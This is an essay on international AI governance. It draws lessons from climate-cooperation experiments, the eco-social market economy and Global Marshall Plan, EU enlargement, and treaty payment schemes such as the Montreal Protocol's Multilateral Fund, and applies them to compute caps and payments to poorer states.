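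In another version, the players knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Each additional chip within that range reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This was worth €0.15 to the player who gave it, on top of the usual €0.05. The expensive chips cost €1, so a player no longer gained by contributing them. But each chip was worth €2 to the whole group, so the players would have done best by giving all 200. Cooperation collapsed instead. Groups still proposed ambitious targets, but their members gave much less than they had pledged, typically leaving the total below 100, where the loss was certain.

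Barrett and Dannenberg also tried a version with a known threshold but an uncertain loss, between €10 and €20, and found that it made little difference. If the result carries over to AI, governments could disagree a good deal about how bad a disaster would be and still cooperate, provided they agreed on what would trigger it.

Many people accept that an AI disaster would be terrible, but nobody can currently say at what level of compute or capability it becomes likely. Scientists set planetary boundaries at the cautious end of this kind of uncertain range, which in the game would mean a target of 200 chips. That was the right target for the group, but the players had no selfish reason to meet it. Each could reasonably hope that fewer chips would be enough, or that their own would not make the difference. A state considering one more large training run could reason the same way.

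More research would help only if it narrowed the range enough. With the payoffs above, a player gains from giving the last expensive chip only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide. In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width and found a sharp change of this kind. Groups often avoided disaster when they knew the threshold almost exactly, and usually failed when the range was somewhat wider. Reducing the uncertainty about AI from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 would be a great scientific achievement, but it might not change what any government did.

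Students playing once for a few euros are a rough guide to how states behave, because states meet repeatedly, can reward or punish each other and may care about more than their own payoff. Careful AI developers also cannot make up for a reckless one, as a generous player could for a mean one in the game. But there are few leading developers, and they might find it easier to build trust.

A treaty can also create a sharp threshold where no natural one exists. Suppose a member state that permits a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP loses access to other members' chips and markets. It would then face a definite penalty at a known point, wherever the real danger begins. Scientists would still have to advise on where to set the threshold and when to move it, but governments would have a reason to stay below it even if they weren't certain the scientists were right.

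## The eco-social market economy and the Global Marshall Plan

The eco-social market economy, an idea from Austria and Germany, is an attempt to let companies respect planetary boundaries without losing business to less careful rivals, and to let poorer countries respect them without staying poor. It combines a market economy with binding environmental and social rules and transfers to poorer groups or states. Companies still compete on price and quality, but they can't gain an advantage by polluting or mistreating workers. The Global Marshall Plan is a proposal to spread this model by paying poorer countries to adopt the rules.

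### From West Germany to Austria

The eco-social market economy grew out of West Germany's social market economy, which combined free prices and laws against cartels with social insurance. The economist Alfred Müller-Armack coined the term "social market economy" in 1946, and Ludwig Erhard, economics minister from 1949 to 1963, put much of the idea into practice. It drew on ordoliberalism, a German school of economics which held that the state should set and enforce the rules of competition but leave production to companies.

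Josef Riegler, an Austrian farmers' leader who became vice-chancellor, wanted to add environmental protection to the social market economy. Eco-Social Forum's *About us* dates his concept to 1989 and his founding of the organisation to 1992. Riegler writes in *Die Ökosoziale Marktwirtschaft* that nobody opposes sustainability, but prices, taxes and subsidies reward unsustainable behaviour, and only a few idealists will pay extra to act sustainably. He thought bans, appeals and inspections had achieved too little.

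Riegler's remedy was to make polluters pay for the damage they cause, and to tax work less and resource use more. He also wanted less bureaucracy and a state that was lean but not weak. The law had to set environmental costs equally for all companies, because otherwise the careful ones would lose business. He repeated his motto, "Let the market protect the environment!", in natur&land (2023).

Franz Josef Radermacher, a mathematician and computer scientist at the University of Ulm, applied the idea to the world economy. In *Demokratie, Zukunft Nachhaltigkeit*, Radermacher (2017) compares a market to a sport, in which competition drives performance but the rules determine what the game is. One set of rules makes the market work by granting the freedoms to own property, make contracts, innovate, and borrow or lend. A second set, which takes priority over the first, protects people and nature,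 for example through a yearly limit on the world's carbon dioxide emissions or a minimum daily income for everyone.

Radermacher sums this up as "market economy plus sustainability equals eco-social market economy." He concedes that this equation is almost a tautology. It follows from his definition, so it can't show that such an economy would be prosperous or that governments would agree to it.

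Riegler relies mainly on prices and Radermacher more on limits, and the difference matters for AI. A company can pay a price and carry on, which is acceptable if the payment covers the harm. But no AI company could pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets, and nobody knows what price would reflect the risk. Charges or legal liability might work for common, measurable harms such as faulty medical advice, but a design constraint on frontier AI would have to be a limit rather than a price.

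### Money in return for standards

Low wages and lax rules are among the few advantages that many poor countries have in world trade, so they can see a common standard as a way to take those advantages away. The Global Marshall Plan is meant to solve this through an exchange in which rich states co-finance development and open their markets, and poorer states adopt common standards, such as a ban on child labour and the duties in existing environmental treaties. Eventually the World Trade Organization (WTO) would enforce these standards alongside its trade rules.

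Sixteen civil society organisations launched the initiative at Frankfurt airport in 2003, with Radermacher and Riegler among its leading figures. The name, which Al Gore had already used in a 1992 book, recalls the American programme that helped rebuild western Europe after 1947. Brookings' *A global sustainability program* notes that economists disagree about how much that programme contributed to growth, but credits it with ending a mood of extreme pessimism.

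The Global Marshall Plan initiative proposes several sources of money:

- Rich countries would give 0.7% of national income in development aid, a United Nations target since 1970. The initiative puts the extra money needed at about $150 billion a year.
- Levies would fall on world trade, financial transactions and aviation fuel. Supporters have estimated that a tax of 0.01–0.02% on financial transactions could raise $30–40 billion a year.
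- Governments would share out carbon dioxide permits equally per person, and countries with low emissions could sell the permits they did not need.
- The International Monetary Fund (IMF) would create special drawing rights, a reserve asset that governments can exchange for hard currency.

The aid figure is out of date. The main donors gave about $212 billion in 2024, or 0.33% of their national income, so reaching 0.7% would have taken roughly $240 billion more. Several of the largest donors, including the United States, Germany and Britain, have cut aid since.

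Levies run into the free-rider problem that the plan is meant to solve, because traders can move to a country that does not charge them. France and Belgium passed laws to tax currency trading, but Global Policy Forum reports that neither would take effect unless other EU states took part. Special drawing rights need no new tax, but the IMF distributes them by each member's quota, which broadly follows the size of its economy. When it created $650 billion worth in 2021, most went to countries that did not need them.

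Estimates of the total cost vary widely. A 2009 United Nations report called for more than $500 billion a year to help developing countries grow while coping with climate change, according to Scoop's *Plan To Promote Development And Save The Planet* (2009). Radermacher, in *Twelve Action Lines For a Better World*, puts the cost of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals alone at about $1.5 trillion a year. Bothe, Chancel and colleagues (2026) modelled a fund for climate, infrastructure, education and health, paid for by the world's richest people, that would spend up to 8–10% of world output a year between 2030 and 2060, or about $10 trillion a year at the world economy's current size.

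### Double factor ten

Radermacher (2012), in *Double Factor Ten*, argues that the world could become ten times richer in 70 years without putting more strain on the environment. The first factor of ten is growth in output. The rich countries' economies would grow fourfold and the developing countries' 34-fold. These numbers fit together only if the rich countries start with 80% of world output:

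| | Output at the start | Growth factor | Output after 70 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 80 | 4 | 320 | 2.0% |
| Developing countries | 20 | 34 | 680 | 5.2% |
| World | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.3% |

Radermacher also assumes that the population of the developing countries doubles, so output per person there would grow 17-fold. If rich countries start with a fifth of the world's people and their population stays the same, the ratio of their average income to that of the developing countries falls from 16 to a little under four. Radermacher compares the resulting balance to that within Europe.

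The second factor of ten is efficiency. If each unit of output causes a tenth of the damage, ten times the output causes the same total damage as before:

10 × 1/10 = 1

Both factors are ambitious. South Korea and China grew at more than 5% a year for several decades, but the developing world as a whole has never sustained such growth for 70 years. Since 2015 the world economy has grown by about 3% a year and greenhouse gas emissions by 0.8%, so emissions per unit of output have fallen by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by a factor of between four and five over 70 years.

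Even complete success would not be enough for the climate. UNEP estimates that five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C, so 70 years of constant emissions would add about 1.4°C. Radermacher calls for separate hard limits on emissions, so his calculation is better read as an argument that growth and environmental protection can coexist than as a climate plan.

Radermacher wants to combine better technology with binding limits because of the rebound effect, which he calls the boomerang effect. His example is the "paperless office", which became the biggest consumer of paper in history.

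Without both, he expects either ecological collapse or what he calls "brazilianisation", in which a small elite keeps its wealth and its access to resources while most people, including many in today's rich countries, become poor. In 2017 he judged these futures probably more likely than a world in balance, partly because intelligent machines could replace skilled workers and make total surveillance possible. He thought only major crises, "in the right dose and the right order", would make governments act.

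### The European Union as a precedent

Radermacher's main evidence that money can buy common standards is the enlargement of the European Union. Ten countries joined in 2004, eight of them formerly communist. Each first had to adopt all of EU law, about 80,000 pages, and could negotiate the timing but hardly any of the content. The EU spent about €3 billion a year from 2000 to 2006 preparing candidates for membership, and much more once they had joined. Poland has since received over €150 billion more than it has paid in.

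The exchange worked well in several respects. In *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier found that candidates widely adopted EU rules once the EU credibly offered them membership for doing so. In *After Conditionality* (2008), Sedelmeier found that in their first four years, the new members complied with EU law better than most of the old ones. In *Institutional Integration and Economic Growth in Europe* (2019), Nauro Campos, Fabrizio Coricelli and Luigi Moretti compared countries that joined between 1973 and 2004 with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. They estimated that without membership, incomes per person would have been about 10% lower on average after ten years.

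The money had less consistent effects. In *Absorptive Capacity and the Growth Effects of Regional Transfers* (2013), Sascha Becker, Peter Egger and Maximilian von Ehrlich studied EU aid to poorer regions in both old and new member states. Only about 30% of the regions, those with a well enough educated workforce and good enough government, grew faster as a result. Co-financing may therefore help the neediest countries least.

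Membership itself was probably the greater reward. It brought access to a huge market, the right to work abroad, a vote on future EU law and, for countries recently under Soviet control, a place in the West. The conditions lost credibility when the offer did. Turkey began negotiations in 2005, but several EU leaders openly opposed its entry and its reforms stalled, though Turkish domestic politics was also a major cause. The EU's influence also weakens once a country joins. Hungary's government weakened checks on its own power for years before the EU froze €6.3 billion of the country's funding in December 2022.

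A worldwide plan cannot offer membership as a comparable reward, because nearly every state already belongs to the United Nations and nearly every large economy to the WTO. China changed thousands of laws and regulations to enter the WTO in 2001, but few important countries are still waiting to join.

The EU was also paying for relatively few people. In 2004 it had about five existing citizens for every new one, and the new members accounted for about 5% of the enlarged union's economic output. Worldwide, there are about five people in poorer countries for every one in a rich country.

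An AI treaty could avoid part of this difficulty by starting with a few states, which could then offer newcomers access to advanced chips, frontier models and members' markets, as "Chips for Peace" proposes. This access would give other states a real reason to join, but the states that control it would first have to agree on the rules.

### What became of the plan

No government or international organisation has put the Global Marshall Plan into effect. Its support came mostly from Germany and Austria. All the Austrian federal states endorsed it, as did the parliament of the German state of Thuringia and the city of Munich in 2007. According to the initiative's website, its network has more than a hundred organisations.

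The plan came closest to national policy in 2017, when Germany's development ministry published a "Marshall Plan with Africa". Radermacher had coordinated a memorandum to the government on the subject the year before. The German programme favoured African countries that carried out reforms, but it was one donor's aid policy and set no binding standards for the world economy.

The initiative's vocabulary spread more widely than its rules. Radermacher observes that international organisations began to speak of "green and inclusive" markets after the financial crisis of 2008, while the WTO's rules stayed the same. He also admits that his approach is losing political support as voters who lost out from globalisation turn to nationalism. Its supporters never persuaded the states that would have to pay. That doesn't prove that paying countries to adopt standards is a bad idea, but an AI version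 would depend on many of the same states.

### AI rules as a frame for competition

Radermacher says little about governing AI. *Twelve Action Lines* lists "control machine intelligence" alongside items on data security and the internet, but proposes no rule for how developers should build AI. Applying the whole scheme to AI, with common design rules and payments to the states that adopt them, is therefore an inference from the eco-social texts.

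*Artificial Intelligence as a Socio-Economic Dilemma* (Hedfeld, 2026) is a closer source for the part about competition within one market. It uses ordonomics, a branch of business ethics that descends from ordoliberalism. Ordonomics holds that when sensible individual choices add up to a bad result, reformers should change the rules instead of asking people to be more virtuous. Hedfeld applies this to AI companies, which are at a competitive disadvantage if they act responsibly alone.

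Suppose five companies each sell an AI service for €100 a month, and thorough safety testing would cost €5 per customer. If only one company tests, it must either accept a smaller profit or charge €105 and lose many of its customers if they can't see the difference. If the law requires all five to test, they all charge about €105 and none falls behind the others. Likewise, if every developer must spend three months on testing before a release, the one that finishes first still releases first.

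Hedfeld goes further and argues that the right rules can make it profitable for companies to take care. Audits and published documentation would let customers recognise a trustworthy system, and companies would then compete to offer one. This seems plausible for a hospital buying diagnostic software but is less convincing for frontier AI, where much of the danger falls on people who are not customers. Hedfeld's paper is conceptual and offers no data on whether such a "market for responsibility" has appeared anywhere.

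His main legal example is the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties according to a system's risk and applies them to every company selling in the EU, wherever it is based. The Act protects careful companies against careless rivals in the EU, but not in other markets, where a competitor may still charge €100. Concern about such disadvantages helped persuade the European Commission to propose in November 2025 delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. *Expert Assessment* (2025) similarly finds that geopolitical competition often undermines AI governance.

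A worldwide frame would remove this disadvantage, and Radermacher insists for the same reason that his own rules must have no loopholes. For AI, the second set of rules could include a required shutdown, testing before release and perhaps a cap on training compute. Hedfeld does not discuss payments between states. Following the model of the Global Marshall Plan, richer members could pay for testing institutes and data-centre inspectors in countries that cannot afford them, making it harder for developers to escape the rules by moving.

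Payments would have little effect on the United States and China, however, where the leading AI developers are based. The Global Marshall Plan is designed to win over countries that need money, and neither of these two would give up a possible military advantage for development aid. Co-financing could extend rules they had already agreed on to other countries, much as the EU extended its own law eastward, but the two would need another reason to agree in the first place.

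### Who would write the rules

Post-growth economists doubt that an economy built on growth can keep to such rules. O'Neill and colleagues argue that competition, profit and speed pull AI development away from safety. They would treat AI as a commons and favour tools that people direct over agents that act on their own. In Pueyo's thought experiment, engineers have solved the technical problem of making AI pursue the goals it is given, but competition still ends badly, with governments serving the markets.

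Radermacher partly agrees, writing that in finance and on digital platforms, companies now often impose the rules on states. AI companies and their investors try to do this too. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new American political group that had more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation.

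But growth economies have kept some demanding rules for a long time. Aircraft makers have competed for decades under strict safety certification, and flying has become extremely safe. The Boeing 737 MAX is an exception that supports the critics. American regulators had left much of the checking of the aircraft to Boeing, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. An AI regulator that depended on developers for its expertise would also be tempted to let them check their own systems.

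Radermacher is also closer to the post-growth school than his tenfold growth figure suggests. He puts environmental protection first and accepts that growth within its limits could be negative. He keeps growth as an aim mainly because people with different interests compromise more easily when there is more to share, and because he thinks few voters would choose to become poorer.

Economic liberals worry about the opposite, that uniform rules will protect large companies and rich countries from competition. Compliance often has a fixed cost. A cost of €2 million a year would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with revenue of €10 billion, but 20% for one with €10 million. Europe's data protection law (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives this view some support. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022)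 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared around that time and that the number of new ones fell by half. Hedfeld, too, warns that excessive regulation can stifle useful innovation.

Liberals also value differences between national rules because governments can learn from one another's mistakes. This is a good argument for leaving most uses of AI to national law, but a weaker one when a danger could spread to every country before anyone had learned from it.

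A treaty could spare small companies by covering only the largest developers. California's law reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Being fair to poorer states is harder. A compute cap set just above today's best models would let the leading countries keep what they have and stop others from going further, and offers of money might look like payment for staying behind. Developing countries raised a similar concern in 1996, when they secured a WTO declaration that labour standards must not become a tool of protectionism or threaten the advantage of low-wage countries.

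Money alone would not remove that suspicion. The countries that joined the EU in 2004 had to accept laws that others had written, but after joining they could vote on new ones. Poorer states could reasonably ask for the same in an AI treaty, including a say in where the limits lie and when to change them.

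## Payments to poorer states in return for compliance

Governments never funded the Global Marshall Plan, but they have tried smaller versions of the same exchange. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has paid factories in developing countries to give up ozone-destroying chemicals, and Norway has paid Guyana to keep its forest standing. Under the Kyoto Protocol, companies in developing countries could sell credits for cutting emissions. Richer states have also promised climate finance, which is much larger and more loosely defined, and includes grants, loans and private investment. The results have ranged from very good to perverse, depending mostly on what each scheme measured and how it set the price.

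### The Multilateral Fund

The parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Fund in 1990 to cover developing countries' agreed incremental costs. Suppose a refrigerator factory has to stop using CFCs. New equipment costs $1 million and the replacement gas costs an extra $100,000 a year, but the new equipment saves $40,000 a year in electricity. If the Fund covers two years of running costs, the incremental cost is:

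$1,000,000 + 2 × ($100,000 − $40,000) = $1,120,000

The owner would have to pay for any extra capacity. Costs also had to be "agreed". The parties drew up a list of eligible costs, and the Fund capped what it would pay for each kilogram of chemical eliminated, so a company could not set its own price.

Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the committee that approves projects. If they can't reach a consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group, which stops donors from imposing conditions alone or recipients from awarding themselves money.

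At first the Fund mostly paid factories one at a time. From the late 1990s it relied more on agreements with governments, which received instalments after independent checks confirmed that the country had stayed below its agreed limit. In 1999, for example, the Fund promised China $150 million over ten years to close its CFC factories, and China ended most production in 2007, ahead of the 2010 deadline. Even with payment, checks were still needed. Scientists later traced a large part of the illegal CFC-11 emissions to eastern China.

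The sums are small for a worldwide industrial change. The Multilateral Fund's budgets from 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion, but some money is counted twice because a new budget can include money left over from the last one. The fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, or about $425,000 per project.

Every three years an expert panel estimates what developing countries will need, and the parties then negotiate the budget. The panel estimated $1.23–1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica, but in November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the rest is unspent from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls the support adequate, while EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it fell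 short of real needs. The unspent balance suggests that lack of money isn't the only thing holding projects back. Still, the new budget is 28% below the record $965 million for 2024–2026. Even when the parties approved that record budget, some delegations questioned whether contributions were binding, according to the trade publication Refindustry.

The panel expects the funding need to fall to $600–700 million in 2033–2035. A factory that has replaced its equipment rarely has a reason to change back, so the Fund can pay it just once.

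However, a change in the rules can require new payments. Many companies replaced CFCs with HFCs, which the Kigali Amendment now restricts, and these companies are eligible for payment again under a document from the Ozone Secretariat. An AI treaty might face similar claims each time it changed its required safety features.

### Norway's payments to Guyana

Forest covers more than four-fifths of Guyana, and gold mining is the main reason people clear it. In 2009 Norway promised Guyana up to $250 million by 2015 if it kept deforestation low. Satellite images would show how much forest the country lost each year. Guyana would earn $5 for each tonne by which its carbon dioxide emissions from forest loss fell below a baseline.

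The baseline was awkward because Guyana was already losing very little forest, about 0.03% a year. If the two governments had used that rate, Guyana would have earned almost nothing for continued good conduct, while a country with a bad record could have earned a lot by slowing down. They eventually chose 0.275%, halfway between Guyana's own rate and an average of 0.52% for developing countries. With about 18 million hectares of forest and an actual loss of 0.05%, the formula would credit Guyana with saving:

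18,000,000 × (0.275% − 0.05%) = 40,500 hectares a year

At 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, this comes to almost 15 million tonnes, worth about $74 million. Norway limited the windfall by capping the total and reducing payments if deforestation rose much above its recent level.

Anand Roopsind, Brent Sohngen and Jodi Brandt (2019) estimated the payments' real effect in *Evidence That a National REDD+ Program Reduces Tree Cover Loss and Carbon Emissions*. REDD+ is the United Nations' name for forest payments of this kind. Like Almer and Winkler's study of Kyoto, theirs compared the country with a weighted combination of others, which economists call a synthetic control. From 2010 to 2015, Guyana lost 35% less tree cover than this combination, avoiding about 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Its losses rose again after the payments ended.

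The payments therefore seem to have worked while they lasted, but at a higher price than $5 a tonne. Guyana avoided fewer tonnes of emissions over six years than the formula could credit in one year. If Norway paid the full $250 million, each tonne actually avoided cost about $20. That may still be a fair price, but it is four times the official one because the baseline was generous.

Guyana's case also shows a difficulty that the Multilateral Fund mostly avoided. The payer has to keep paying for as long as it wants the forest protected, because the forest can still be cleared in any later year and the gold under it stays valuable.

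### Credits for destroying a pollutant

Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) issued one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide emissions, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, that a project in a developing country avoided. It was meant to find the cheapest emissions cuts, and the cheapest were cuts in HFC-23, one of these other gases.

HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The CDM counted one tonne of it as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories could burn it for less than €0.20 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent and sell the credits for around €10. The rules allowed a factory to claim credits for waste of up to 3% of its refrigerant output, so for 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant it could earn:

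30 × 11,700 = 351,000 credits, worth about €3.5 million

Burning the HFC-23 would cost about €70,000. In *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007), Michael Wara calculated that manufacturers could earn almost twice as much from HFC-23 credits as from the refrigerant. He estimated that buyers would spend about €4.7 billion on the credits by 2012, whereas paying the factories' costs directly would take less than €100 million.

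The high price encouraged factories to make more waste. Lambert Schneider found in *Perverse Incentives under the CDM* (2011) that some plants produced less HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant during periods when they could not claim credits for it. The CDM's administrators had foreseen part of the problem, so they set the 3% ceiling and excluded new factories, but a plant below the ceiling could still gain by producing more HFC-23.

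In 2013 the European Union stopped accepting credits for destroying HFC-23. India ordered its manufacturers in 2016 to burn the gas at their own expense, and the Kigali Amendment now requires its parties to destroy it as far as practicable. The Ozone Secretariat notes that scientists still observe more HFC-23 in the atmosphere than countries' reports account for.

An AI treaty could repeat this mistake by rewarding developers or states for deleting dangerous models or dismantling large computing clusters. If the reward exceeded the cost of building them, developers and states would profit from building more.

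### The promise of climate finance

In 2009 rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, counted $83 billion in 2020 and found that the total first passed $100 billion in 2022, two years late. It has kept rising since then, and *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* (Thwaites 2026) gives the 2024 figure as $136.7 billion.

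Governments never agreed on what to count as climate finance. Most of the public money came as loans, which the OECD's total includes at face value even though recipients must repay them. When the OECD reported $62 billion for 2014, India's finance ministry replied that the only solid figure was about $2.2 billion in payments from dedicated climate funds. Donors and recipients could therefore differ by a factor of almost thirty on how much had been provided, and so disagree about whether donors were keeping their promises.

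In 2024 governments set a new climate-finance goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, within a wider aim of $1.3 trillion from all public and private sources. But Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, finds that rich countries have pledged $11.7 billion a year in public money for the next few years, down from about $40 billion. Most earlier pledges ran out in 2025, the United States has withdrawn, and Britain is the only major donor to have announced a new multi-year pledge. Germany, France and Japan may still do so, which could raise the figure somewhat. Carbon Brief reports that governments at the climate summit in Antalya also failed to decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation.

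South Africa's energy-transition partnership was an attempt at a more specific bargain. In 2021 the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union offered $8.5 billion to help the country move away from coal, which supplied more than four-fifths of its electricity. Only about 4% of the offer was grants. South Africa estimated it needed about 1.5 trillion rand over five years, more than ten times what the donors had offered.

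South Africa's state power company, Eskom, closed one old coal plant in 2022, but after severe power cuts the government let it keep three others open until 2030. The United States left the partnership in 2025 and withdrew about $1 billion. The partnership helped the country plan, and other donors joined later. But the donors had mainly offered loans towards a very large investment programme. They had not agreed on the extra cost of closing each plant, or paid that cost when the plant closed.

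### What made payment work

The four cases differ on a few points that a negotiator could check in advance:

| Scheme | What others could measure | Baseline | Payer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | Chemicals produced and consumed | Each country's reported past use | Richer parties, through three-year budgets | Agreed incremental cost |
| Norway and Guyana | Forest lost, from satellite images | Negotiated, and far above Guyana's own rate | One willing donor, until 2015 | $5 per credited tonne |
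| HFC-23 credits | Gas destroyed | Past waste rates, which factories could influence | Companies and governments with emissions limits | Market price, about 50 times the cost |
| South Africa's partnership | Plant closures and investment | Closure dates that the government could postpone | Several donors, one of which left | Mostly loans, with no agreed cost per closure |

Inspectors could weigh the HFC-23 that a factory burned quite accurately, and buyers paid for the credits in full, but the scheme still failed because the seller could produce more of the gas and the price bore no relation to the cost. The Multilateral Fund was the only scheme that did reasonably well on all four points, though the Protocol's trade measures also pushed its members to comply.

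### What the Oxford study recommends for AI

*Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines how to pay for AI's "triad" of data, algorithms and compute in low- and lower-middle-income countries. It compares nine international funds in health, climate, infrastructure and technology, including the vaccine alliance Gavi, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and the Green Climate Fund.

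It says the better funds share control, let recipients draw up their own plans, provide predictable money, measure results clearly and guard against corruption. For example, a vote at the Global Environment Facility passes only with the support of 60% of its members and of donors providing 60% of its money. Gavi ties some payments to vaccination rates and revises its measures each funding cycle.

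The paper also describes two common failures. Commercial interests can capture a fund, as when drug companies with seats on Gavi's board helped keep prices opaque. A fund that relies on a few donors can end up serving their priorities, as in Liberia, where the Global Fund's donors chose indicators that displaced local health targets. South Africa's partnership, which the paper calls the "Just Transition Transaction", does badly on most counts, including independent audits and local leadership, though the paper credits it with adjusting its plans as it went.

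Velasco and colleagues derive a design for AI funds from these cases. No contributor would have more than 20% of the votes, donors would commit money for three to five years, and the fund would hold enough cash for 12 months. Each country would propose an investment plan covering data, algorithms and compute, which independent experts and a board with balanced membership would review. The country would then receive money for the first year, and later payments would depend on results.

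The recommendations are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin, as the paper largely acknowledges by calling its findings hypotheses. According to its annexes, donors dominate the Global Fund and have influence at Gavi, two of the funds the paper treats as successes. If shared control were essential, these two should have done worse. AIDS deaths in the countries the Global Fund supports fell by 73% between 2002 and 2023, but cheaper drugs and a large American programme also contributed.

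The comparison also leaves out the Multilateral Fund, the clearest example of paying states to comply with a treaty. This is because the comparison is meant to help poorer countries use and adapt AI rather than to get them to accept limits on its design. The proposed payment system could serve either aim. A country might receive its second instalment after publishing a set of medical data or after setting up a data-centre registry.

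### Proposals to share AI's benefits

The "Chips for Peace" proposal would share AI's benefits with states that accept limits on AI. It follows the bargain in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons and received a right to peaceful nuclear technology. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning, Stephen Clare and colleagues, distinguishes sharing the resources for building AI, such as compute, from sharing access to finished systems or the money they earn.

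The form of the benefit matters a great deal for a treaty on AI design. A member that breaks the rules can keep chips it has already received and use them for purposes the donors never intended. Access to a model or a cloud service is easier to withdraw, and the provider can see roughly how much computing each customer uses. Money is the most flexible benefit. A health ministry might do more good by spending it on nurses than on compute, and Velasco and colleagues warn that AI spending can draw scarce funds away from health and education.

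The United Nations is working to build AI capacity in developing countries, not to pay them for compliance. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, its members asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to propose voluntary ways of financing AI in those countries. In 2025 he suggested a Global Fund for AI, a platform to coordinate donors, and a system for matching offers of equipment or services with countries that need them. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called for $3 billion for the fund.

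The money had not arrived by May, when Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish, who uses a single name, still described the fund as a proposal in a policy brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. They cite construction costs of at least $5–6 million per megawatt for data centres in the Asia-Pacific region. At that price, $3 billion would pay for 500–600 megawatts of buildings, and the chips to fill them would cost several times as much. The fund could pay for a lot of training, data and rented computing, but not for a large data centre in every poor country.

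### What would the money buy?

Most poorer states have no frontier AI development to stop, but they could promise, in return for payment, not to host unlicensed data centres. This would matter if strict rules in the United States and China led developers to look for other locations. The incremental cost would be modest, mainly inspectors and lost investment. If a licensing office cost $3 million a year, 100 countries would need $900 million over three years, a little less than the Multilateral Fund's budget for 2024–2026.

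The countries most likely to host large AI projects are not poor. The United Arab Emirates is building a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts. Access to advanced chips would give it a reason to comply, whereas a payment designed for a country as poor as Malawi would not. Payments would do more to stop smaller projects from spreading to countries with weak regulators, which may become important if training a dangerous model gets cheaper.

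A treaty could also provide payments for adopting standards. Passing a law that requires AI systems to have a working shutdown costs a government almost nothing, but it needs skilled staff to test whether the systems comply. Payments could fund a testing institute shared by several countries, much as the Multilateral Fund pays for training refrigeration technicians. Donors should pay for tests the institute has carried out rather than for the law, since a state could easily pass the law and not enforce it.

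Some donors might mainly want legitimacy, because a treaty with only a dozen rich members would look like a cartel. *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development agency, finds that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are party to none of seven major international AI initiatives. But a signature is a poor thing to pay for, because it changes nothing by itself, and people may doubt that a government supports a rule if it was paid to sign.

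### Conditions as a form of control

Many developing countries already think others make the decisions about AI. Narayanan and Danish argue in the South Centre brief that the present system marginalises these countries' priorities. They want finance for infrastructure, technology transfer and more meetings in the global South, so that people who cannot easily get visas for Geneva or New York can take part. They do not propose that developing countries accept design constraints in return. They see the support as a condition of fair participation, so a donor who presents it as a reward for compliance would start the negotiation badly.

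UNCTAD takes a similar view of capacity but is more open to binding rules. It wants shared computing facilities modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory used by researchers from many countries. It also proposes a centre to give technical help, like the one that serves developing countries under the climate convention. Companies would have to disclose how their AI systems work and what effects they have, at first voluntarily and later under threat of fines or restrictions. These duties would fall mainly on large companies, whereas a conditional transfer would put duties on the poorer states.

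Equal votes would answer part of the concern about control, as they do in the Multilateral Fund. Conditions can also bind the donor. The 1992 climate convention recognises that how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on finance and technology from richer ones. An AI treaty could likewise suspend a poor state's duty to run inspections if the promised money did not arrive. That would be fair, but the safety the treaty provides would then depend on donors' budgets, which climate finance suggests may be unreliable. A reserve like the one Velasco and colleagues propose would give members a year to find another donor.

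Giving poorer states an equal vote on how to spend the money would not remove the suspicion that they were being paid to stay behind in AI. Non-nuclear states have made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades, because the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and still have their weapons. The offer would be easier to defend if the limits also applied to the donors.

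### Subsidised compute and the spread of risk

A fund that provides compute to make AI safer may also give more of it to people who misuse it. For now the amounts are too small to matter much for training. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. A national centre with 1,000 such chips could do about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP a day. It would need almost eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which a company with 100,000 chips could finish in a month.

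This reassurance is temporary. If training efficiency triples every year, after three years the same centre could train an equally capable model in about three and a half months. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so the centre could also use a dangerous open-weight model that someone else had trained.

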